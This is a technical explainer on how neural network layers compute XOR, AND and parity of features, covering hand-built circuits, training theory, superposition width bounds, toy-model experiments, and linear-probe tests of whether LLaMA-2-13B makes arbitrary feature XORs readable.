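Lowering the bias and correcting the reading vectors have different effects once there is a third feature. Suppose c has a direction of length 1 that overlaps u and v by 0.2 each, adding 0.4 to the neuron's input. With the bias at −1.2, the neuron wrongly outputs 0.4 when only a and c are true. A bias of −1.6 prevents this error too, but it reduces the output for "a and b without c" from 1.2 to 0.8. Shi and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for nonlinear decoders in general, which suppress small interference but also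 shrink the true values. Correcting the reading vectors avoids the shrinkage, since the neuron's weights can be perpendicular to c's direction. With more features than dimensions, a neuron can't do this for every feature at once.

### Features at the wrong strength

The bias of −1 also assumes that a true feature has strength exactly 1. If both features are present at strength 0.8, the neuron returns 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 when both are true, and the XOR readout is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 where it should be 0. The difference circuit has no bias, so a common change of strength only rescales its output:

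| Strength of a true feature | Sum circuit, one true | Sum circuit, both true | Difference circuit, one true | Difference circuit, both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

At strength 0.8, a threshold of 0.6 still separates the cases in the sum circuit. Below two thirds, the output is higher when both features are true than when only one is, so no threshold works. Between one half and two thirds, a newly fitted readout could still recover XOR, because the neuron still responds when both features are true. At one half, the neuron never responds, so the ab term disappears. At strength 2, the output is the same for one true feature as for none.

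The difference circuit also tolerates overlap between the two directions. If their inner product is 0.2, the weights u − v give 0.8(a − b), and the circuit returns 0.8 times the correct value. Its weakness is interference from other features. ReLU(b − a) passes on any positive disturbance, whereas the neuron in the sum circuit blocks small disturbances because it stays off until its input passes 1.

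Both circuits tolerate independent variation in the strengths of a and b equally well. If each strength can be anywhere from 1 − δ to 1 + δ, both circuits output at most 2δ when both features are true and at least 1 − δ when only one is, so XOR stays separable as long as δ is below one third.

### Features that are only separable

Features that are linearly separable but have no accurate readout are an extreme case of varying strength. In the square example of Hänni and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ run from −1 to 1, and each feature is true when its coordinate is above zero. Three neurons make AND linearly separable there, contrary to their claim. But no MLP layer gives AND an accurate readout, because inputs where AND is true lie arbitrarily close to inputs where it is false, and an MLP layer has a finite *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how much its output can change per unit of change in its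 input.

If a readout of the layer changes by at most L per unit of input, rising from ε to 1 − ε takes an input distance of at least (1 − 2ε)/L. For L = 100 and ε = 0.1, that distance is 0.008. A steeper layer gets a narrower strip of borderline inputs wrong, but the strip never disappears.

The two-neuron XOR circuits fail on the square even by the standard of separability. The difference circuit returns 0.8 at (0.9, 0.1), where both features are true, and only 0.2 at (0.1, −0.1), where one is. Four neurons do better:

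½[ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)].

The absolute value of this expression is the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|. The expression is positive when the coordinates have opposite signs and negative when they have the same sign, so its sign gives the correct XOR everywhere except on the two axes, where it is zero.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, give this expression as the smallest optimal network for XOR. The network needs four neurons under their setup, which codes false as −1 and true as +1, uses no biases, and puts the threshold at zero. A neuron without a bias cannot be active at both x and −x, because its weighted input changes sign. So (1, −1) and (−1, 1) each need their own neuron with a positive output weight, and (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each need their own with a negative output weight.

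### Other sources of the product

Many recent language models, including the Llama family, use *gated MLPs*, in which each unit applies an activation function to one weighted sum and multiplies the result by another. If one sum equals a and the other equals b, a single unit can compute ab up to a constant factor. In the Llama models, the activation function is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 0 at 0 and about 0.73 at 1, so the unit returns about 0.73ab, which a larger output weight can rescale to ab.

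Attention can also multiply two features. At each token position, an attention head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds up vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights. Suppose a head at the current position divides its attention between an earlier token that carries b and another token that contributes nothing. If the token carrying b gets weight 0.88 when a is true at the current position and 0.12 when a is false, the head's output is 0.12b + 0.76ab. If the weights did not depend on a, the output would be a fixed multiple of b, with no ab term.

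Normalization is a weaker source of the ab term. Before each layer, a transformer typically rescales the activation vector to a standard length, so every feature that is present slightly shrinks the readings of the others. Take perpendicular directions of length 1 for a and b, and let the rest of the vector be perpendicular to both with a squared length of 8. After division by the total length, the reading for a is 1/√9 ≈ 0.333 when only a is true and 1/√10 ≈ 0.316 when b is also true, which gives an ab term of about −0.017. Recovering XOR from it takes a weight of about 117 on this reading, which would amplify small amounts of noise enough to obscure the result. Normalization probably matters more as a cause of the strength problem, since it makes a feature's strength depend on everything else in the vector.

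The embedding table, the first step of a language model, can make XOR readable without multiplication because it assigns each token in the vocabulary its own vector. If a is "the token starts with a capital" and b is "the token ends in *s*", the tokens *cat*, *cats*, *Cat* and *Cats* have four separate entries, and training can place them anywhere, including at the corners of a tetrahedron. A readable XOR of two properties of the same token may therefore come straight from the table. When the two properties belong to different tokens, a later layer has to combine them.

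### Parity of many features

The sum circuit extends to the parity of n features. Parity depends only on t, the number of features that are true, and alternates between 0 and 1 as t increases. A single layer of n neurons, each reading t, can follow this zigzag:

ReLU(t) − 2ReLU(t − 1) + 2ReLU(t − 2) − … ± 2ReLU(t − n + 1).

The first neuron makes the output rise with t, and each later one reverses the slope. If the residual stream carries t, n − 1 neurons are enough. *Breaking Through* gives an equivalent construction that adds the outputs of n threshold units with alternating signs.

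Computing parity takes far fewer neurons when the features are sparse. If at most k features are ever true at once, the number of true features, t, never exceeds k, so the neurons from ReLU(t − k) onwards never switch on and the layer can leave them out. For example, if at most two of 1,000 features are true at once, the parity of all 1,000 is t − 2ReLU(t − 1), which takes one neuron and the carried sum t.

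The other way to build parity is a tree. The first layer computes the XORs of pairs of features, and each later layer computes the XORs of pairs of the previous layer's results. For eight features, this takes three layers and 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 XORs. For n features, it takes about log₂ n layers and n − 1 XORs. Each XOR needs one neuron if the residual stream carries its inputs and two otherwise, so the tree doesn't save neurons over the single layer. It also leaves intermediate results in the activations, so a probe could find the XORs of certain pairs at an early layer and the parity of all n features only later.

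The single layer is more sensitive to feature strength than a tree of difference circuits, because the error in t grows with the number of true features. Suppose there are three features, each with strength 0.8 when true. Two true features give 1.6 − 2(0.6) = 0.4, and three give 2.4 − 2(1.4) + 2(0.4) = 0.4, so the readout is the same for an even and an odd count. The tree returns 0.8 for odd counts and 0 for even counts.

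### Whether gradient descent finds these circuits

So far the weights have been set by hand, but a trained network learns them from examples. According to *Breaking Through*, no broadly effective method for training multi-layer networks existed in 1969, when Minsky and Papert published their results. *Backpropagation*, which later became the standard method, works backwards from the output to calculate how the error would change with each weight. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Paul Werbos described backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made it widely known with a paper in *Nature* in 1986.

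Gradient descent on the four-case problem finds both hand-built designs. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions. In two, the neurons have opposite input weights and no bias, as in the difference circuit. In the other four, the neurons' input weights point in the same direction and their biases differ, as in the sum circuit.

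Networks of the same design can compute different functions away from the four training cases. Of the two networks with opposite input weights, for example, one has positive output weights and the other has negative ones. Theiss and colleagues group the six solutions into two families that solve the task with different functions. For each network, they measured how similar the hidden activations were for every pair of inputs. These similarities were almost uncorrelated between networks from opposite families, so networks that compute XOR can represent the four cases differently in their hidden layers.

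In a harder version of the problem, the two relevant features are mixed in with many others. Each example has d inputs, each randomly −1 or +1, and the label is the XOR of two of them. No single input is correlated with the label, so a linear method has no signal to learn from. As LaBonte and Muthukumar summarize it, Glasgow proved in 2024 that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step, can train a two-layer ReLU network to solve this problem using a number of examples proportional to d times a power of log d. That network is trained directly on XOR labels, which a language model never receives. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can build an XOR circuit when XOR reduces the loss, but it doesn't cover pairs of features whose XOR is not useful.

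*Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) extends the analysis to normally distributed inputs, where the label depends on whether two coordinates have opposite signs. Many inputs lie close to an axis, so the problem of merely separable features arises again.

Each neuron starts with small random weights, including small components along (1, −1) and (1, 1) in the plane of the two relevant inputs. In a neuron with a positive output weight, the component along (1, −1) grows by a factor of about 1 + 0.25η per step, where η is the step size, while the component along (1, 1) stays small. In a neuron with a negative output weight, the reverse happens. The neurons end up in four groups, with weights along (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Together they form the four-neuron circuit above, with many copies of each neuron.

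For any fixed distance ε between 0 and 1, if both relevant coordinates of a new input are further than ε from zero, the probability that the network classifies it correctly approaches 1 as d grows. The bound on the average loss is weak. It is proportional to 1/√(log log d), which, ignoring the constant, falls only from 0.62 to 0.55 as d goes from a million to a trillion. In the simulations, the trained network misclassified only points extremely close to an axis.

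Gradient descent may not build the circuit if something simpler predicts the label nearly as well. LaBonte and Muthukumar added a shortcut to the ±1 version of the problem, a third input that equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. SGD learned the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and the shortcut then suppressed the growth of the XOR weights. They prove that if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, then after roughly the number of examples that would suffice to learn XOR without the shortcut, accuracy tends to 100% where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0% where it disagrees. For a fixed λ, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns XOR in a separate group of neurons, while the neurons that read the shortcut remain.

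## Computing many Boolean combinations with few shared neurons

One ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two features, and their XOR can then be read linearly from that neuron and the two features. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so a network with a separate neuron for each pair would need that many neurons, while an MLP layer in a large language model has tens of thousands. If such a model makes the XORs of arbitrary pairs linearly readable, the pairs have to share neurons.

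Hänni and colleagues posed this as the *Universal-AND* problem. The input consists of m Boolean features, at most s of which are true at once. A single layer of d ReLU neurons must produce activations from which a linear readout can recover the AND of each pair of features to within an error ε. Each pair can have its own readout, and the aim is to minimize only the number of neurons.

Sparsity lets different ANDs share neurons. When three of 1,000 features are true, only three of the 499,500 pairwise ANDs are true, so two ANDs that share a neuron are rarely both true on the same input.

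### Random connections and averaged readouts

In the construction of Hänni and colleagues, each neuron reads a random subset of the features. It has weight 1 on each feature with probability p and weight 0 otherwise, and its bias is −1. Its output is therefore

ReLU(t − 1), where t is the number of true features in its subset.

Each neuron switches on when any two features in its subset are true, so its output doesn't identify which two. To read "a AND b", the readout averages the outputs of the roughly dp² neurons whose subsets contain both a and b.

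If a and b are both true, every neuron in this group outputs at least 1. Another true feature adds 1 to the neurons that also read it, which are about a fraction p of the group. If only a is true, a neuron in the group outputs 0 unless it also reads another true feature. If neither is true, it has to read two other true features before it responds, which happens in about a fraction p² of the group for each pair of them. With three true features and p = 1/16, the typical readings are:

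| True among a and b | Other true features | Typical reading | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1.063 | 1 |
| one | 2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| neither | 3 | 0.011 | 0 |

The reading is never too low, and the typical excess is at most about (s − 1)p. Averaging is needed to keep the error small, because a single neuron that reads a, b and a third feature is off by 1 whenever a and the third feature are true. In a group of 2,000 neurons, only about 125 have that problem, and they raise the average by 0.06.

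### How wide the layer has to be

A guarantee has to cover every pair and every allowed input, not just the typical readings. That includes pairs whose shared neurons happen to overlap too much with a third feature's neurons. Hänni and colleagues set p = log²m/√d, so that each pair shares about log⁴m neurons, and prove that a width of order log⁸m/ε² is enough.

As m grows, this becomes a vanishing fraction of the number of pairs, but m must be very large. Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸ of a million is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. An error of ε = ¼ multiplies this by 16, giving 4 × 10¹¹. A million features have 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so even ignoring the unstated constant factor, the formula gives almost no saving over one neuron per pair.

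The design can do far better than the formula suggests. With a million features, at most three of them true, p = 1/16 and 500,000 neurons, each pair shares about 1,950 neurons, and a third feature connects to about 122 of those. The error stays within ¼ as long as no third feature connects to more than twice its expected share of any pair's neurons. A standard Chernoff bound puts the chance of exceeding that limit at about 10⁻²⁰ at most for any one combination of a pair and a third feature. There are 5 × 10¹⁷ such combinations, so random connections satisfy the condition for all of them with a probability above 99%. 500,000 neurons are therefore enough to compute 5 × 10¹¹ ANDs, or one neuron for every million pairs.

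The saving is much smaller with fewer features. For 1,000 features, the same calculation asks for about 220,000 neurons, against 499,500 pairs.

All of this assumes that each feature reaches the layer as a separate input. In a language model the features are likely to be in superposition, so a neuron has to read them along overlapping directions. Hänni and colleagues keep the same network but replace each input with a linear readout of that feature, which adds interference. The width then grows as a power of m. Their theorem gives √m/ε² times powers of log m, while the paper's abstract gives m^(2/3). For a million features, √m is 1,000 and m^(2/3) is 10,000, leaving out the ε and logarithmic factors.

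A rough count supports the larger figure for this design. With random feature directions in d dimensions, a neuron that reads q features picks up an error of about √(q/d) from each true feature outside its subset, so q must be well below d. For pairs to share any neurons, p must be at least about 1/√d, so q = pm must be at least about m/√d. Both conditions can hold only if d^(3/2) > m, or equivalently d > m^(2/3).

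### From ANDs to XORs

The identity a⊕b = a + b − 2ab turns each AND readout into an XOR readout if readouts of a and b are also available. Those two readouts have to come from the residual stream, because they can't be computed from the shared neurons. When a is the only true feature, every neuron's input is 0 or −1, so the whole layer outputs 0, as it does when no feature is true.

If a and b are exact, an AND error of ε becomes an XOR error of 2ε. With the typical readings in the table, the XOR reading is 0.75 when exactly one feature is true, −0.125 when both are, and −0.02 when neither is. The AND readings are never too low, so the XOR readings are never too high. In the example with a million features, where the AND error is at most ¼, every true XOR reads at least 0.5 and every false one at most 0. A threshold of 0.25 therefore classifies all 5 × 10¹¹ XORs correctly.

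Larger combinations need ANDs of more features. Hänni and colleagues obtain the AND of n features from the same design by lowering the bias to −(n − 1) and raising the connection probability. They then write any small Boolean circuit as a weighted sum of ANDs, with an error that grows with the number of terms. For parity the growth is steep, because the weights double with each additional feature in a term:

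| Features in the parity | Largest possible error, if every AND is within ε | A threshold of ½ is safe for |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2ε | ε < 1/4 |
| 3 | 10ε | ε < 1/20 |
| 4 | 36ε | ε < 1/72 |

XORs also behave differently from ANDs once a network has more than one layer. If three of 1,000 features are true, three pairwise ANDs are true, but 2,991 pairwise XORs are, because each true feature forms a true XOR with each of the 997 false ones. Hänni and colleagues build deep networks by alternating layers that compute ANDs with layers that reduce the accumulated interference, but these networks require that only a few features are true at every stage. A probe can form the XOR of any pair in such a network, but passing all the pairwise XORs to the next layer as features would break that condition.

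### Storing features and computing them

The width needed to store sparse features grows only logarithmically with their number, but computing new features requires far more width. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) study how wide a network must be to compute m′ features when both its inputs and outputs are in superposition. Their main task is to compute a chosen list of m′ pairwise ANDs, and the same network design must be able to compute any such list, given suitable weights.

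Adler and Shavit get their lower bound by counting. Different lists of pairs need different weights, and m′ pairs can be listed in m′! orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is of order m′ log m′. For a million outputs, that is about 18.5 million bits, so a single square matrix of 8-bit weights has to be about 1,520 wide. In general, if a network has a fixed number of n × n layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, n must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). The argument holds for any activation function, and Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that make mistakes on a fixed share of the inputs (less than half).

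They also construct a network that comes close to this limit, with a width of order √m′ · log m′. It gives exact answers when at most two inputs are true. Allowing more true inputs multiplies the width by a factor that grows exponentially with their number.

The construction uses two kinds of code. In an *output channel*, each AND gets its own random set of neurons, and both of its inputs have weight 1 on every neuron in the set. In an *input channel*, each input gets a random set of neurons, and the AND of two inputs is computed on the neurons their sets share, as in Hänni and colleagues' design. Output channels work well for inputs used in few ANDs, but an input used in many would feed a large share of the neurons and interfere with the other channels. Adler and Shavit set the threshold at m′^(1/4) ANDs per input.

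The widths from the two papers look inconsistent. With all pairs of m features, m′ is about m²/2, so a width of √m is of order m′^(1/4), well below Adler and Shavit's minimum of about m′^(1/2).

| Task | Width, up to a constant factor | Value of the formula at one million |
|---|---|---|
| Store m′ features, few of them true | log m′ | 20 |
| All pairs of m separate inputs (Hänni and colleagues) | log⁸m/ε² | 2.5 × 10¹⁰/ε² |
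| All pairs of m inputs in superposition (Hänni and colleagues) | √m/ε² or m^(2/3), times powers of log m | 1,000/ε² or 10,000, before the logarithms |
| Any chosen list of m′ ANDs, lower bound (Adler and Shavit) | √(m′ log m′) | 4,500 |
| Any chosen list of m′ ANDs, construction (Adler and Shavit) | √m′ · log m′ | 20,000 |

As Shi and colleagues explain, the bounds apply to different tasks. Computing every pair is one fixed task, so the network's weights don't have to encode a choice of pair. The readout weights select the pair, and Hänni and colleagues do not count those weights.

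That is the right way to count for a linear probe, because the researcher picks the pair and the probe's weights come from outside the network. A network that has to pass a chosen list of ANDs to its next layer needs weights that encode the list, so Adler and Shavit's limit applies. A network may therefore contain many more combinations that a probe can read than it could compute for its next layer.

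### A trained network for all pairs

All the weights so far were set by hand or drawn at random. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on the Universal-AND problem to see what gradient descent would do. In the main setting, exactly three of 100 features were true on each input, and the network had 1,000 neurons to handle all 4,950 pairs. Each feature had its own input coordinate, and a trained linear readout produced the AND of every pair.

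Only three of the 4,950 ANDs are true on each input, so a network that always output 0 would be right 99.94% of the time. Newgas therefore weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two true features counted equally.

Unlike in the sparse design, every neuron in the trained network had a substantial weight on every feature. The weights took one of two values, with no apparent pattern in which features got which. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the weights and −0.25 for the rest. The network used all its neurons for every pair of features, even when it had enough to give each pair its own.

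For any pair a and b, the neurons fall into four classes according to the signs of their two weights. With p = 0.75 as the share of positive weights, the classes are:

| Class | Weight on a | Weight on b | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | p² = 56% |
| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | p(1 − p) = 19% |
| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | p(1 − p) = 19% |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | (1 − p)² = 6% |

(Newgas prints the share of class C as p(1 − p), but the shares would then not add up to 1.) If the bias is 0.05 and no other feature is true, the outputs and two combinations of them are:

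| a | b | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first combination is AND and the second is XOR. The four class columns are linearly independent, so the same neurons give all 16 functions of a and b, including a and b themselves. In the sparse design, by contrast, XOR needs help from the residual stream. Newgas gives a formula for reading a as well, but as printed it returns b. Exchanging B1 and B2 corrects it:

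a = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C.

The table leaves out the other true features, and they are not a small correction. Each one adds 0.1 or −0.25 to a neuron's input, which is at least as much as most of the entries in the table. With exactly three true features, a neuron's input is 0.35 if all three have positive weights there, and it drops by 0.35 for each negative weight. The neuron is therefore active only if none of the three true features has a negative weight on it. Averaged over the random weights of the other features, the class outputs become:

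| a | b | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.197 | 0 | 0.197 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.263 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both combinations still work on average. A + C − B1 − B2 is zero in the first three rows, and B1 + B2 − 2C is zero in the first and last. Only the scale factors change, from 4 to about 3.8 for AND and from 6.7 to about 5.1 for XOR.

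The readings vary around these averages, more for XOR than for AND, because the XOR readout puts its largest weight on class C, which has only about 62 of the 1,000 neurons. If the weights of different neurons are independent, the typical error when neither feature is true is about 0.11 for AND and 0.24 for XOR. A threshold of ½ would then misread XOR in about 2% of those cases, and AND almost never. A fitted readout could reduce both errors, and quadrupling the number of neurons would halve them. Newgas also notes that XOR takes larger weights than a single feature does, and argues that this affects which direction a probe will tend to find.

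Newgas uses a noise estimate to explain why training favors the dense design. The variance of a readout is of order s²/d in the dense design and s/(√d · log²m) in the sparse one, so the dense design should have the lower variance whenever s grows more slowly than √d/log²m. Individual neurons are noisier in the dense design, but the readout can average over many more of them.

The estimate relies on several approximations that Newgas does not prove, and it is of little use for explaining the network in the experiment. For m = 100 and d = 1,000, √d/log²m is about 1.5 with natural logarithms, which is below s = 3. The sparse design's connection probability would be 0.67, so it would not be sparse. Newgas gives a second reason that is more convincing at this size. Training included weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, and spreading a readout over k neurons divides its penalty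 by k. Fixed random weights in the first layer, which already make ANDs readable, increased the loss by only a constant factor.

The dense circuit depends on sparsity. As s rises, the interference in each neuron grows as √s, while the differences between the four classes stay the same. From about s = 10, and especially with no more neurons than features, the network began to learn simpler solutions. In some runs it learned to output roughly 0.4(a + b) for each pair, which is 0.8 when both features are true and 0.4 when one is. That output has no ab term, so it doesn't help to read out XOR. In other runs, training left the first layer's weights near their starting values and fitted only the readout.

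### Networks trained on a fixed list of ANDs

A network that needs to compute only certain ANDs can learn a different design. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks, most with one hidden layer, on Boolean formulas such as ORs of several ANDs. They found output channels in these networks and call the design *feature channel coding*.

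In an example from Adler and colleagues, neurons 4 and 10 compute the term "x₃ AND x₆". Both inputs have weight 1 on these neurons and the bias is −1, so each neuron computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1). Other terms use their own sets of neurons, which may overlap slightly. In trained networks the weights are not exactly 1 and the biases are not exactly −1, but their signs follow the same pattern. For some of the networks, Adler and colleagues could recover the whole formula from the signs of the weights alone.

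The patterns appeared in the weights much more often than expected by chance, and they formed gradually during training. When the formulas grew too large for their codes to fit into the available neurons, accuracy broke down, and the networks did not seem to learn another method.

Adler and Shavit's distinction between input and output channels helps explain why these networks differ from Newgas's. In the Universal-AND problem with 100 features, each feature takes part in 99 of the 4,950 ANDs. Adler and Shavit's threshold, m′^(1/4), is about 8 for 4,950 ANDs, so every feature is well above it, where input channels work better. Output channels work better for a formula where each input appears in one or two terms.

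In Newgas's network, every neuron responds to every pair, so the XOR of any pair is readable. With output channels, x₃⊕x₆ is readable because the network already computes "x₃ AND x₆" for its task, but x₃ and x₂ feed into the same neuron only where two codes happen to overlap. Whether arbitrary XORs become readable therefore depends partly on how many different combinations the training task requires.

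### Whether trained toy models compute more functions than they have neurons

Researchers have also studied whether training produces shared neurons in an even simpler task, and the answer has changed twice. The network has 100 inputs, most of them zero at any one time, and must output the ReLU of each one using only 50 ReLU neurons. If it used a separate neuron for each input, it could handle only half of them.

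*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced this model and reported a lower loss than a network would get by computing 50 of the functions perfectly and ignoring the rest. Braun et al. called the result *compressed computation* and already suspected that it might not depend on sparsity the way computation in superposition should.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The original network stored its inputs along slightly overlapping directions and added them directly to its output, so each input slightly affected the outputs for the others. Training it is equivalent to training a plain layer on the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the inputs linearly. The network could lower its loss by fitting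 the Mx term.

Bhagat and colleagues then removed M. An ignored function has a mean squared error of 1/6, so ignoring half of the functions gives an average loss of 0.083 per function. On sparse inputs, the network without M did no better than that. A network trained with M reached the same loss as soon as training continued without it. With random mixing matrices, the advantage grew with the size of M up to a point.

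In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) kept the clean target but changed the loss from the mean squared error to the mean fourth power of the error. The network then learned all 100 functions about equally well, whereas under squared error it still learned only half of them. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, gave the shared solution.

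The exponent in the loss can change which solution is best. Suppose a network can either get half its outputs exactly right and miss the others by 1, or spread the error and miss every output by 0.75. The first option has the lower mean squared error (0.5 versus 0.56), but the second has the lower mean fourth-power error (0.32 versus 0.5).

In the shared solution, each input has large positive weights on five to seven neurons, which form its code, and each neuron is shared by ten to twelve inputs. To test whether these codes identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one input onto another input's neurons. In every pair they tested, the largest output became the one for the second input. They also rebuilt the network from its codes and three numbers (one value for the large weights, one for the small weights and one for the scale of the readout).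 The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with about 28 times for the solution that ignores half the inputs. Randomly generated codes did almost as well as the learned ones once their overlaps were reduced.

This is good evidence that a trained layer can compute more functions than it has neurons. The codes resemble the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, although the task involves continuous values and no ANDs. The outputs are consistently too small, with about 81% of the correct slope according to Shi and colleagues. The result also depends on the loss, as it did for Newgas, who had to give more weight to the rare cases where an AND is true. Language models are trained on a different loss, the negative log-probability of the correct next token, and the toy models do not show which solution that loss favours.

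## Testing whether a language model makes an XOR linearly readable

Toy networks show how one layer could make the XORs of many feature pairs readable. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models do this for pairs they have no evident reason to combine. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, gave the name *representation of arbitrary XORs* (RAX) to the claim that they do. In its strongest form, the claim is that whenever linear probes on a language model can classify a and b accurately, a linear probe can also classify a⊕b accurately.

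### How the claim arose

RAX came out of a dispute about *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method for finding a model's knowledge without labelled examples. CCS takes two versions of each question, one with a positive answer attached and one with a negative answer, and fits a probe whose readings on the two should add up to 1. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind asked about the sentiment of reviews and added the same word, randomly either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of both versions. In many runs, CCS then sorted the questions perfectly by their last word, but its accuracy on sentiment was 50%.

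Marks thought this result should be impossible. Both versions of a question end in the same word, so a probe for "ends in Banana" gives them the same reading, and the two readings add up to 0 or 2. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, replied that the probe had learned an XOR:

| Text ends in | Answer attached | "ends in Banana" ⊕ "answer is negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 1 |
| Banana | negative | 0 |
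| Shed | positive | 0 |
| Shed | negative | 1 |

The readings for each question now add up to 1. CCS classifies a question by averaging the reading on the positive version with one minus the reading on the negative version. The average is 1 for every Banana question and 0 for every Shed question.

This explanation works only if the XOR is linearly readable. Shah said it was in this case. He also guessed that XORs of features are common in language models, though he did not expect one for every pair. Marks ran his experiments to refute Shah but ended up agreeing with him.

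### The steps of a test

1. Choose two features with no natural joint meaning. Their AND matters here as much as their XOR, because a separate direction for any function with an ab term makes a⊕b readable. "Contains the word *New*" and "contains the word *York*" would be a bad pair. Their XOR is useless, but their AND is nearly the same as "mentions New York".
2. Build a set of texts in which all four combinations are equally common and nothing else in the text goes along with them.
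3. Confirm that a probe can read each feature by itself. If it can't read a, a failure on a⊕b is no evidence against RAX.
4. Choose the layer and the token before looking at any XOR results.
5. Fit the XOR probe to some of the texts and measure its accuracy on the rest.
6. Compare that accuracy with 75%, the most that a linear readout of a and b can score on four equally common cases.

The choice of layer matters because the network can combine features at the chosen token only after they have reached it. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes small transformers trained on a rule in which each cell's next value is the parity of three neighbouring cells. After the first layer, linear probes could partly read the neighbours' values, but a probe for the XOR was at chance. After the second layer, the XOR probe reached 98.4%. This shows that a linear probe can find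 an XOR that the network has computed, but will miss it if applied one layer too early. The result is not evidence for RAX, because the task required this XOR.

Testing every layer and reporting only the best one overstates how accurately the XOR can be read. With 600 held-out texts, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. In a 40-layer model where every layer has a true accuracy of 75% and the errors are independent, the best layer will score about 79% on average. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations. Choosing the layer on a separate set of texts avoids this bias.

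The comparison with 75% also needs care, because logistic regression without an ab term may score lower. It has nothing to fit when the four cases are exactly balanced, so small imbalances in the training examples determine its decision boundary. It can compute OR, which scores 75%, the negation of OR, which scores 25%, or something that scores 50%.

An accuracy of 75% can come from OR or from a weak XOR signal, and the accuracies for the separate combinations tell them apart:

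| Readout | Neither true | Only b | Only a | Both true | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Noisy XOR | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If the noise in the readings is alike in all four combinations of a and b, a readout without an ab term cannot be right more than half the time in every combination. If it were, its typical readings would separate the XOR cases, which is impossible without an ab term. Accuracies clearly above 50% in all four combinations are therefore evidence of an ab term, even when overall accuracy is below 75%.

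### Statements about cities

Marks tested LLaMA-2-13B, a model that Meta released in 2023, with activation vectors of 5,120 entries. He used about 1,500 statements that place a city in a country and about 1,500 negations of them. To half of the statements and their negations he added the prefix "Alice:", and to the rest "Bob:". Three features describe each text: has_alice, has_not (the text contains the word "not") and label (the statement is true). Four of his examples, with two of the XORs worked out, are:

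| Text | has_alice | has_not | label | has_alice⊕has_not | has_not⊕label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: The city of Calgary is in Canada. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob: The city of Chicago is not in the United States. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice: The city of Tijuana is in the United Arab Emirates. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each combination of has_alice and has_not covers about 750 texts. Marks recorded the layer 14 residual stream at the final token, which is always a full stop. He had used the same position in earlier work on truth, so he did not pick it for its XOR results. He fitted logistic regression to 80% of the texts and measured accuracy on the other 20%, about 600 texts.

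In every case he checked, he found probes with "perfect or very-near-perfect accuracy" for the XORs. This can't be due to chance, because even 95% accuracy on 600 texts would be 11 standard errors above 75%.

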